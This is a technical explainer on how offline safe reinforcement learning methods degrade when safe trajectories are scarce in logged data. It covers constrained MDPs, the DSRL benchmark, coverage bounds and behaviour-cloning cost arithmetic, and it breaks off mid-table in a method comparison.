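# How offline safe reinforcement learning degrades when safe trajectories are scarce

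## What is offline safe reinforcement learning, and when are safe data scarce?

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed log of past behaviour and requires the policy to keep its expected harm below a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. This could be dangerous for a car or an infusion pump in service, so offline methods train without taking new actions. The safety limit applies to a second number, the cost, which measures harm separately from reward.

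An offline learner cannot explore to find safer ways to act. It has to learn them from logged episodes in which a person or an earlier program behaved safely, and in many logs those episodes are a minority. How this affects the policy's reward and safety depends on the learning method and on exactly what is scarce.

### The constrained decision problem

The running example is a company's log of 1,000 drives. For each time step, the log contains a state (the car's speed and position, the road, the traffic nearby), the action the driver took (steering and acceleration), a reward for progress towards the destination, and a cost. The cost is 1 if the car hit something, left the road or broke the speed limit at that step, and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs from one complete drive.

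The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action, a reward function, a cost function that is never negative, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps, the total reward is $R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$ and the total cost is $C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the task as

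$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[C(\tau)\right]\le\kappa .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state, and $\kappa$ is the cost budget, the largest expected total cost per episode that the policy may incur. With $\kappa=20$, the car may spend an average of up to 20 time steps per drive in violation.

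Because the budget applies to the average, a policy that incurs a cost of 10 on each of nine drives and 100 on the tenth meets a budget of 20, with an average of 19. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint. They count a limit on the expected total cost among the most popular, because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward. One stricter version requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, which the policy above would fail. Another sets a limit at every time step.

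Some policies that are safe on average still exceed the cost budget quite often. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained policies to imitate only the safe episodes of fifteen simulated tasks. Mean cost stayed within budget on twelve of the fifteen. Pooled over all fifteen, the chance that a single episode exceeded the budget could still be as high as 24 percent (a one-sided 90 percent upper confidence bound).

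### Learning from a log

In the offline setting, the learner receives only the trajectories. The behaviour policy is whatever produced them, usually a mixture of sources such as careful drivers, hurried drivers and perhaps an old autopilot. The learner does not normally know what is in the mixture.

The simplest way to use the log is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the logged actions from the logged states. Over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of state-action pairs it solves

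$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The formula includes neither reward nor cost, so a policy cloned from a log of reckless driving will tend to drive recklessly, and one cloned from a mixed log will reproduce some blend of its drivers' behavior.

Other methods try to improve on the log, and for that they need to judge actions by their consequences. A cost critic is a learned estimate of the future cost of taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards:

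$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}c_{t'}\ \Big|\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

Many algorithms also discount later costs. With an accurate critic, a method can reject an overtaking manoeuvre that gains time now but ends in a collision ten steps later. Offline, the critic has to learn this from the log, and it must also score actions that no logged driver took in a given state. Its estimates for those actions are extrapolations, and there are no new drives to correct them.

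That is one form of distribution shift, the gap between the situations in the data and those the learned policy meets when it acts. It affects cloning too. A car driven by a cloned policy that drifts slightly towards the kerb may reach a position that no logged driver occupied, where the policy has no example of how to steer back. How far the log protects against this depends on its coverage, which is how well it contains the states and actions that a good safe policy would visit. A very large log of motorway driving can still have poor coverage for a policy that must cross a town.

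### The DSRL benchmark

Liu and colleagues built DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the field's standard benchmark for comparing methods on the same logs. It has 38 tasks in three simulators and over 75,000 trajectories. SafetyGymnasium supplies 21 tasks, in which simulated robots reach goals or press buttons among hazards, or run under a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym supplies eight, with shorter episodes, and the driving simulator MetaDrive supplies nine. Each task has between 651 and 5,728 trajectories. The MetaDrive tasks have 1,000 each, and their costs come from collisions, leaving the road, and speeding, as in the example.

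For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, then merged the resulting trajectories. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver model. The behaviour policy behind a DSRL dataset is therefore a deliberate mixture of cautious and risky agents.

A density filter then removed redundant trajectories from the DSRL data wherever many had similar total cost and total reward, leaving the rest more evenly spread. This keeps the data diverse, but it also means that the proportion of safe trajectories in a DSRL log depends partly on how the benchmark was assembled, so it does not estimate how often any real driver or robot behaves safely.

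A cost-reward plot shows each trajectory in such a log as a point, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical. In most of the running, circling and driving tasks, the upper edge of the points rises to the right, so the most rewarding trajectories are also costly. Liu and colleagues found no such clear rise in the navigation tasks with random layouts. In those tasks, a robot may start with a free path to its goal and finish with high reward and no cost, more through luck than skill. A low-cost trajectory is therefore only weak evidence that the policy that produced it is safe.

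DSRL reports two scores for a trained policy $\pi$. Normalised reward places the policy's average reward $R_\pi$ between the lowest and highest rewards observed for the task:

$$R_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{R_{\pi}-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}} .$$

The published formula multiplies this by 100, while the published tables use the scale from 0 to 1. Scores slightly above 1 or below 0 can occur. Liu and colleagues fix $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ per task and not per dataset, which is convenient for the study of scarcity, since removing trajectories from a log leaves the yardstick where it was. Normalised cost divides the policy's average cost $C_\pi$ by the budget:

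$$C_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{C_{\pi}+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. Above 1, the policy is unsafe.

### The same log at different budgets

A safe trajectory is one whose total cost is at or below the cost budget. The safe share is the fraction of a dataset's trajectories that are safe, and the safe count is the number that are. All three depend on both the budget and the log. DSRL tests driving policies at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The invented figures below show the effect of these budgets on the example log and on the normalised cost of a policy whose cost averages 15 per drive.

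| Cost budget | Safe trajectories out of 1,000 | Safe share | Normalised cost of a policy averaging 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9% | 1.50 |
| 20 | 240 | 24% | 0.75 |
| 40 | 560 | 56% | 0.38 |

The log is the same in every row, but tightening the limit from 40 to 10 would make a mostly safe dataset mostly unsafe. The last column shows how averaged benchmark results can mislead. DSRL averages normalised cost over its three budgets, so this policy would score about 0.88 and count as safe, even though it exceeds the tightest budget by 50%.

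The share of safe trajectories also differs from the safety of the behaviour policy. If nine drives in ten have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 200, then 90 percent of the trajectories are safe at a budget of 20, but the driver's average cost is 29, which is over budget. The safe label also ignores how far an episode exceeds the budget. Haroon and Fleming point out that an episode with a cost of 26 counts as unsafe against a budget of 25, just like one with a cost of 250. A log with many episodes slightly over budget can therefore look much poorer in safe data than it is.

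### How scarce safe trajectories are in practice

Haroon and Fleming put the safe share of each benchmark pool between 9 and 52 percent. The table lists six of these pools. Its safe counts are approximate because they are Haroon and Fleming's shares multiplied by the dataset sizes that Liu and colleagues list.

| Task | Cost budget | Trajectories | Safe share | Safe count | Steps per trajectory |
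|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 10 | 940 | 9.0% | 85 | 100 |
| BallCircle | 10 | 886 | 9.7% | 86 | 200 |
| HopperVelocity | 20 | 2,240 | 11% | 250 | 1,000 |
| CarCircle | 10 | 1,450 | 11.4% | 165 | 300 |
| DroneRun | 10 | 1,990 | 28.0% | 560 | up to 200 |
| CarRun | 10 | 651 | 46.2% | 300 | 200 |

These shares apply to strict budgets. For the BulletSafetyGym tasks (all but HopperVelocity in the table), Haroon and Fleming used a budget of 10, the tightest of the three that DSRL prescribes, and a looser budget can only raise the share. None of their twenty tasks involves driving, and all the data are simulated. Liu and colleagues named their reliance on three simulators as a limitation and asked for real-world datasets. The range of 9 to 52 percent should not be assumed to hold for road traffic, hospital records or industrial plants, where the people who produced the logs had their own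 reasons to be careful.

### Four meanings of "scarce"

When researchers call safe data scarce, they may mean that safe trajectories make up a small share of the dataset, are few in number, earn little reward, or miss important states. A dataset can have any one of these problems without the others, and the remedies differ.

A low safe share means that unsafe trajectories outnumber safe ones. The BallRun log has about ten unsafe trajectories for every safe one, so any method that uses the whole log trains mostly on examples of what to avoid. The share can fall even if no safe trajectories are lost. The company's log has 1,000 drives, of which 240 are safe at a budget of 20. Adding 1,000 reckless drives would halve the safe share to 12 percent but leave the safe data unchanged.

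A low safe count means that a dataset has few safe trajectories, however many unsafe ones it contains. The count matters most after filtering, which means selecting whole trajectories to train on and discarding the rest. Discarding a random half of the company's log leaves the safe share at about 24 percent but cuts the safe count to about 120. In the table, CarRun has a much higher safe share than DroneRun but little more than half as many safe trajectories. BallRun and HopperVelocity have similar safe shares, but BallRun's safe trajectories total about 8,500 time steps and HopperVelocity's about 250,000.

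Having safe trajectories that earn little reward is a different problem from having few safe trajectories. If every safe drive in a log comes from a driver who crawls along at walking pace, a policy that imitates those drives will be safe but useless, even if there are hundreds of them. A tempting dataset is one dominated by high-reward, high-cost trajectories, with few safe ones. Liu and colleagues made a version of this by deleting, within the lower half of the cost range, the trajectories in the top half by reward. Policies trained on the remaining data usually had high reward and high cost in the BulletSafetyGym tasks. Because the deletion lowers both the number and the quality of safe trajectories, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

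DroneRun may be a natural case of safe data that are plentiful but, by themselves, not very instructive. Haroon and Fleming found that a policy cloned from the whole log earned a reward of 383 at a cost of 36.5, against a budget of 10. A policy cloned from only the 560 safe trajectories had zero cost and a reward of 160, with wide variation between training runs. The task does permit high reward within the budget, since the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that picks actions to match a requested reward and cost, earned 402 at a cost of 2.9 from the full log. DroneRun is the only dataset in the study whose episodes can end early, so a short flight that achieved nothing could well count as safe.

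Safe trajectories can also miss important states. Suppose the company's safe drives all took place in light traffic. They might be numerous and quick, but none would show a safe merge into a dense queue, because every driver who attempted one exceeded the cost budget. The same problem could arise in DSRL's navigation tasks, which have random layouts. If an episode is often safe because its layout was easy, then selecting the safe episodes also selects the easy layouts, and the hard ones appear mainly in unsafe trajectories. A real fleet log might be an extreme case, with nearly every drive safe and hardly any record of how a driver got out of trouble.

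It is hard to prove from results alone that a policy is unsafe because the data lack the necessary states. On two navigation tasks, PointButton2 and PointCircle2, Haroon and Fleming cloned only the safe trajectories and still got average costs of 32.9 and 44.2 against a budget of 25. They conclude that these pools contain no safe subset that a filter could select. Their supplementary results cast doubt on this for PointCircle2. Cloning the trajectories chosen by a filter trained on 400 labelled trajectories gave an average cost of 12.8, and CDT, trained on the full log with a target cost of 5, reached 10.2. The log evidently contained enough data to learn a safe policy, even though cloning its safe trajectories did not produce one, so whether coverage is sufficient depends on the method.

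### Graceful and brittle degradation

Reward alone is a misleading measure of how well a method copes with shrinking safe data, because a policy that keeps its reward by exceeding the cost budget has failed at the task. A method degrades gracefully when its reward falls smoothly as safe data shrink while its cost stays within the budget. It is brittle when a small loss of safe data makes its cost abruptly exceed the budget. For example, a driving policy that degrades gracefully gets slower, which its owner will notice and can decide to accept. A brittle one may seem fine when trained on a log with 15 percent safe drives but crash without that warning when trained on one with 12 percent.

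*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on increasingly unbalanced datasets, and includes one method that degrades gradually, RCDT, and one that may be brittle, CDT. On HopperVelocity, at data settings of 100, 30, 20 and 10 percent, RCDT's normalised reward fell from 0.80 to 0.70, 0.66 and 0.63, and its normalised cost never exceeded 0.86. CDT was stable from 100 to 30 percent, with reward near 0.6 and cost below 0.5. At 20 percent its cost jumped to 1.50 and its reward dropped to 0.24, but at 10 percent its cost fell to 0.27. The jump fits the definition of brittleness, but the recovery on even poorer data suggests that some of it was variation between training runs, and a single result above the cost limit is weak evidence of a sudden failure.

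The horizontal axis of a degradation curve can be either the share or the number of safe trajectories, and two methods can rank differently depending on which is used. Deleting safe trajectories lowers both, while adding unsafe ones lowers only the share. Liu and colleagues varied the size of whole datasets, which is closer to testing the number.

Some outcomes fit neither definition. On DroneRun, the filtering method that Haroon and Fleming propose kept cost at zero, but reward fell to 42, about a ninth of what cloning the whole log earned. The policy stayed within budget but earned too little to count as a success, which a report of cost alone would hide. A method may also be unsafe before any trajectories are removed, and so have no safe performance to lose. On eight navigation tasks, CDT exceeded the budget with the complete log, even when its cost target was a fifth of the permitted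 cost.

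## Why should a smaller share of safe trajectories hurt?

A log with few safe trajectories can harm a policy in two ways. It gives the learner few examples of good safe behaviour, so estimates of that behaviour's reward and cost are imprecise. It also consists mostly of unsafe behaviour, so a method that keeps its policy close to the log will pull the policy towards that behaviour. A larger log with the same safe share reduces the estimation error but not the pull, because it is just as unsafe on average.

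### How well a log covers a safe policy

Theorists measure coverage by comparing how often a policy and the log visit the same state and action. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

which is the fraction of its time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the fraction of logged steps that contain the same pair. The single-policy concentrability coefficient of a target policy $\pi^*$, usually the best policy within the budget, is the largest ratio between the two:

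$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

"Single-policy" means the log has to cover only this policy, not every policy the learner might consider. If the best safe driver spends 2 percent of the time braking behind merging lorries, and this makes up 0.1 percent of the logged steps, the ratio for that pair is 20. If it never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite.

Now suppose that the target policy produced a share $q$ of the log, and that other drivers, with occupancy measure $d^{u}$, produced the rest. Then

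$$\mu(s,a)=q\,d^{\pi^*}(s,a)+(1-q)\,d^{u}(s,a)\ \ge\ q\,d^{\pi^*}(s,a),$$

so $C\le 1/q$. If the target supplied 5 percent of the log, no ratio exceeds 20. The ratio reaches 20 if there is some state in which the other drivers never do what the target does. The argument assumes that all trajectories have the same length and that the log weights early and late steps as $d^{\pi}$ does.

To see how $C$ affects precision, consider estimating the target policy's average cost per step from the log. The learner can weight each logged step by the ratio $w=d^{\pi^*}/\mu$, so that steps typical of the target count for more. The weighted average has the right expected value, and the variance of each term is at most

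$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[w^2c^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\left[w\,c^2\right]\le C\,c_{\max}^2,$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. With $N$ independent samples, the standard error is therefore at most

$$c_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\ \le\ \frac{c_{\max}}{\sqrt{qN}} .$$

The product $qN$ is the number of samples that came from the target policy. A log of 10,000 samples with 5 percent from the target policy and a log of 1,000 with 50 percent both contain 500 target samples, so they have the same bound. Reducing the share from 50 to 5 percent at a fixed $N$ makes the bound about 3.2 ($\sqrt{10}$) times worse. Adding reckless drives lowers $q$ but leaves $qN$, and therefore the bound, unchanged.

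This calculation assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of one drive depend on each other. A thousand drives of a thousand steps each therefore contain far fewer than a million independent observations, and the cautious choice is to count each drive as one observation.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost of poor coverage

An upper bound on the error may only reflect a weak method of proof. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, showed that the dependence on $C$ is real for constrained problems with a finite number of states and actions. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable reward, any algorithm needs a number of samples of at least the order of

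$$\frac{\min\{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|,\ |\mathcal S|+I\}\;C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $I$ is the number of constraints. Their $C^*$ limits the largest density ratio, as above, and also the sum of the ratios over all state-action pairs. The limit on the sum reflects the fact that some optimal policy uses at most $|\mathcal S|+I$ pairs, which with one constraint means roughly one action per state. Solving for $\epsilon$ gives an error proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. If $C^*$ equals $1/q$, a tenfold drop in the target's share requires ten times as much data for the same accuracy.

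The lower bound describes the hardest problem with a given $C^*$, so a particular log with few safe trajectories may be much easier to learn from. Chen and colleagues also gave an algorithm that needs only about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as the lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the log comes from one long run instead of independent samples, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows with the square of the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps pass before the starting state has little effect on the current one.

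Their algorithm also guarantees zero violation with high probability by aiming for a stricter limit than the true one. This requires Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Chen and colleagues proved that no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation without this condition. They also assume that the log covers a policy with that margin. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar tightened limit and loses reward of the same order as the estimation error.

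The safety margin suggests that, as safe data shrink, a careful method should lose reward gradually and then lose its safety guarantee. Suppose the budget is 20, the safest policy the log covers has an average cost of 5, and with the full log the learner needs a margin of 3 to allow for estimation error, so it plans for a budget of 17. With a tenth of the safe data, the margin grows to about 9.5 and the planning budget falls to 10.5, so the policy becomes slower but remains safe. With a hundredth, the margin would be 30, which exceeds the slack of 15, and no policy the log covers meets the tightened limit. A method that omits or underestimates the margin has no such protection against estimation error.

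### The pull towards the data

Many offline algorithms penalise a policy for departing from the logged behaviour, because their estimates are unreliable for actions that the log lacks. With a mostly unsafe log, this penalty can work against the cost budget. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, describe the problem with a bound on the gap between the expected discounted cost $V_c$ of the learned policy $\pi$ and that of the best safe policy $\pi^*$:

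$$\left|V_c^{\pi}-V_c^{\pi^*}\right|\le\frac{2c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(d^{\mathcal D}(s),d^{\pi^*}(s)\right)+\frac{2c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first term compares the states in the log $\mathcal D$ with those the best safe policy visits. The second compares the two policies' actions in the states the best safe policy visits.

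For a log in which the best safe policy supplied a share $q$, the state distribution is $d^{\mathcal D}=q\,d^{\pi^*}+(1-q)\,d^{u}$. Subtracting $d^{\pi^*}$ leaves $(1-q)(d^{u}-d^{\pi^*})$, and so

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(d^{\mathcal D},d^{\pi^*}\right)=(1-q)\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(d^{u},d^{\pi^*}\right).$$

This expression depends on the safe share but not on the size of the log. If the distance between the states that safe and unsafe drivers visit is 0.3, the state distance rises from 0.15 at a safe share of 50 percent to 0.285 at 5 percent.

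The bound is too loose to predict an actual cost. With a maximum step cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier $2c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is 200, but no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is informative only if the two distances add up to less than 0.5. Because costs are never negative, a tighter calculation removes the factor of 2, but the remaining multiplier of 100 is still large.

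The state term also rests on an assumption. It treats the learned policy as if it visited the same states as the log, which is reasonable for a policy trained to stay close to the log but not for every policy. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by using the fact that two policies visit similar states if they take similar actions:

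$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(d^{\pi}(s),d^{\pi^*}(s)\right)\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right].$$

Under this inequality, the cost gap is zero if the learned policy acts like the best safe policy in the states the safe policy visits, however much unsafe behaviour the log contains. The pull is thus a property of methods that imitate or stay near the whole log, not an unavoidable limit on offline learning. However, this bound is even looser, with a multiplier of 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99.

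### When a cloned policy becomes unsafe

Behaviour cloning is the extreme case of staying close to the log, and its cost follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that safe episodes cost 10, unsafe episodes cost 60 and the budget is 20. If the clone reproduces the mixture, its expected cost is

$$10q+60(1-q)=60-50q,$$

which is within the budget only if $q\ge 0.8$. At a safe share of 50 percent the cost is 35, and at 5 percent it is 57.5.

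A clone may switch between drivers within an episode, braking like the careful driver at one junction and accelerating like the reckless one at the next. Its average cost is still the same as that of the mixture of drivers. As Chen and colleagues recall, an occupancy measure $d$ determines the policy that generates it, through $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. Behaviour cloning learns exactly this ratio from unlimited data, so a perfect clone visits each state-action pair as often as the mixture did. The identity is exact for discounted costs, but for episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, the state must include the time.

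With a larger log, the clone matches the logged driving more closely but is no safer. In this example, a clone of a million drives with a safe share of 50 percent still has an expected cost of 35. The cost rises steadily as the safe share falls, by half a unit for every percentage point.

The general condition for a budget $\kappa$, with average costs $c_s$ for safe episodes and $c_u$ for unsafe ones, is

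$$q\ \ge\ \frac{c_u-\kappa}{c_u-c_s}.$$

The required share of safe episodes depends strongly on how far the unsafe episodes exceed the budget. With a budget of 25 and safe episodes that cost 10, a clone needs a safe share of only about 6 percent if the unsafe episodes cost 26, but about 94 percent if they cost 250. The safe share alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a clone will be safe.

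Yao and colleagues tested cloning on tempting datasets for six robot tasks, with a cost budget of 20. The cloned policies exceeded the budget on average in all six tasks, with normalised costs from 1.50 to 3.48 (average costs of about 30 to 70). Each average comes from only three training runs, and results vary widely on two tasks, including CarRun, which has the lowest normalised cost (1.50 ± 1.11).

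### What later theorems assume and prove

The theorem by Chen and colleagues applies to problems with few enough states to list. Robots and cars have continuous states, so practical methods use neural networks or other function approximators, and theorems about these methods need more assumptions.

The 2023 work on the primal-dual-critic algorithm replaces the largest density ratio with its root mean square over the log. The required number of samples grows with the square of this quantity, which is

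$$C_{\ell_2}^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[w^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\left[w\right]\le C .$$

This is the ratio averaged over the target policy's visits, so one badly covered pair affects it less than it affects the maximum.

*Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) requires the log to cover only the best safe policy. They argue that the older requirement of covering every policy is unacceptable for safety problems, because the people or programs producing the log would have to visit every dangerous state and action. They also assume that their function class contains the correct density ratio and that all ratios in it are at most some constant $B_w$, which must be at least $C$. After enough training, the loss of reward and the excess cost shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of samples $n$.

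Their bound is proportional to $B_w$, not to its square root, so it scales as $1/(q\sqrt n)$ when $B_w=1/q$. The difference arises because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the weights, proportional to $B_w$, but not on their variance. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) also has an error term that is linear in the largest ratio. These bounds are about 3.2 times larger for the log of 10,000 samples with 5 percent from the target than for the log of 1,000 with 50 percent, although both contain 500 target samples.

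The table shows how the three quantities change with the size and composition of a log. It omits all constants, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Target's share $q$ | Log size $N$ | Target samples $qN$ | Estimation error, $1/\sqrt{qN}$ | Estimation error, $1/(q\sqrt N)$ | State term of the pull, $1-q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 0.141 | 0.632 | 0.95 |
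| 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.95 |

The constants matter when using such a theorem to decide how much data to collect. Suppose $B_w=20$, the discount factor is 0.99, there are a million samples, and the logarithm that measures the size of the function classes is 10. The bound by Zhang and colleagues on the excess cost is then about 54, on a scale where the worst possible cost is 1. The theorem shows how error falls with more data, but it can't certify a policy trained on a realistic log.

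Koirala and colleagues require much less of the log, since their theorem assumes only that the safe share is above zero. They argue that even a single safe sample should suffice with unlimited training, because their method gives more weight to actions with lower estimated cost. Their bound on the excess cost shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/4}$ and contains neither $q$ nor $C$.

The $q$ is missing because of a doubtful step in the proof. The proof starts with the learned policy's error averaged over the states that the best safe policy visits, and rewrites it as an average over logged states, weighted by the density ratio. It then drops the ratio because its average is 1. This is not valid in general, since the ratio may be largest where the policy errs. If the best safe policy visits only states that make up 5 percent of the log, and the learned policy is completely wrong in those states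 and right everywhere else, the true average error is 1. Without the ratio it comes out as 0.05, which is too small by a factor of 20, or $1/q$.

Another step treats a quantity that converges to a normal distribution as if it converged to zero. Without this error, the argument supports only a rate of $N^{-1/4}$. The analysis also assumes that training brings the policy close to the best safe policy in the logged states, although the learner does not know that policy. The theorem doesn't conflict with the lower bound, because for any fixed safe share, a large enough log will overcome poor coverage. However, the theorem doesn't specify how large the log must be.

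More recently, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, analysed a method that first minimises cost and then improves reward. They bound the excess cost by a term of order

$$\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{safe}}}{N}},$$

multiplied by a factor that grows with the size of the neural network. A matching bound for reward contains a separate coefficient, $C_{\text{perf}}$. The square root agrees with the $1/\sqrt{qN}$ argument, but the assumption is stronger than the one Zhang and colleagues make, because the log must cover every policy under consideration.

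The proof also has a gap. It bounds the critic's largest error over all state-action pairs by $\sqrt{C}$ times its root mean square error on the log. Coverage justifies this bound only for the error averaged over a policy's visits, and the error on a rarely visited pair could be much larger.

### When $1/q$ misjudges a log

The limit $C\le 1/q$ can be far too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm with a budget of zero on FrozenLake, an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They collected 200 trajectories of up to 50 steps from a mixture of the optimal policy and a random policy, with optimal shares of 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent. Their algorithm found the optimal path in every case, including the log with no optimal trajectories, for which $1/q$ is infinite.

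The random log worked because the grid has only 256 state-action pairs (64 squares times four actions), while the log could contain up to 10,000 steps. A random walk covers a grid like this reasonably well without ever completing a good path. A car has far more states, and random driving would cover very few of the useful ones.

COptiDICE, an earlier algorithm, sometimes failed despite good coverage. It estimates density ratios and uses them as weights when cloning the logged actions. It did well when 75 percent of the behaviour was optimal but failed to learn a safe policy when most of it was random. When half was optimal, it found a safe path in only about half of the runs.

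Unsafe trajectories can also contain long stretches of good driving. A drive of 1,000 steps with a cost of 60 has 940 steps without a violation. Suppose the best safe policy produced 5 percent of a log, and the other drivers behave as it does except when merging, which takes up 5 percent of its time. If the other drivers never merge safely, the density ratio is 1 outside merges and 20 during them. The maximum is still 20, but the average over the target's visits is $0.95\times1+0.05\times20=1.95$. The corresponding error is about 1.4 times that of a log produced entirely by the target, instead of 4.5 times. This average is only partly reassuring, because the collisions happen during merges and only the safe drives show how to avoid them.

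The log is much better if the reckless drivers merge safely nine times out of ten. One collision may make a whole drive unsafe, but the drive's other merges still show how to merge safely. If those safe merges resemble the target's, the ratio falls from 20 to at most $1/(0.05+0.95\times0.9)$, or about 1.1. To benefit, a method has to learn from parts of unsafe trajectories, which a filter that keeps only safe trajectories would discard.

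The safe share can also overstate how useful a log is, because the $q$ in $1/q$ is the share of trajectories that came from the target policy, not the share within the budget. Suppose 240 of the company's 1,000 drives are safe, but only 12 are both safe and quick, and no other drive handles traffic as those 12 do. The density ratio may be as low as $1/0.24$, or about 4.2, for a policy that only stays within the budget, but it is about 83 for the quick and safe policy the company wants. In the terms Yang and colleagues use, $C_{\text{safe}}$ is small and $C_{\text{perf}}$ is 20 times as large, so the coverage factor in the bound on lost reward is about 4.5 times the one in the bound on excess cost. A policy trained on this log could keep to the budget and still drive far more slowly than in the 12 safe and quick drives.

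## How do methods that train on the whole dataset fail when most of it is unsafe?

Behaviour cloning imitates the logged behaviour, so it learns an unsafe policy when most of the log is unsafe. Other methods that train on the whole log add something to move the policy towards the safe part: a penalty on estimated cost, pessimism about unfamiliar actions, weights on the logged steps, a target cost that the policy is conditioned on, or an estimate of the states from which the policy can still avoid harm. Each addition relies on the safe data in a different way, so each fails differently when those data are scarce.

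### A comparison on tempting datasets

In *OASIS*, Yao and colleagues trained seven existing methods, including cloning, on tempting datasets for six BulletSafetyGym tasks. In each task, a ball, car or drone either runs along a course or moves in a circle. The running tasks give reward for speed and add cost when the robot crosses a side boundary or breaks a speed limit. The circling tasks give reward for following the circle and add cost when the robot goes past a boundary line on either side. In both, a robot can earn more reward by ignoring the limits.

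Yao and colleagues classify datasets by the policies that produced them. A tempting policy has a higher expected reward than the best safe policy, which is possible only if it exceeds the cost budget. A conservative policy has both lower expected reward and lower expected cost than the best safe policy. A method that stays close to tempting data becomes unsafe, while one that stays close to conservative data is safe but earns less reward than it could. They consider both types common because the people who collect the data rarely have the best safe policy.

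Yao and colleagues describe the tempting datasets as containing sparse safe demonstrations and plot the cost and reward of each trajectory. Neither their paper nor their public code guide gives the rule for removing trajectories, or the number or share of safe ones that remained. The share can't be inferred from the clones' performance either. On DroneRun the clone's average cost was about 70, in episodes of at most 200 steps with at most one unit of cost per step. If the dataset had the same average cost, up to about 72 percent of its trajectories could have been safe. The experiment therefore shows how methods behave when good safe trajectories are rare, but its results can't be placed on a curve of performance against the share of safe trajectories.

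The table gives each method's normalised reward, then its normalised cost, at a budget of 20, averaged over three training runs. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a cost penalty to the general offline algorithms BCQ and BEAR. CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning) relies on pessimism, COptiDICE on weights, CDT on a requested cost, and FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning) on a map of states.

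| Method | BallRun | CarRun | DroneRun | BallCircle | CarCircle | DroneCircle | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
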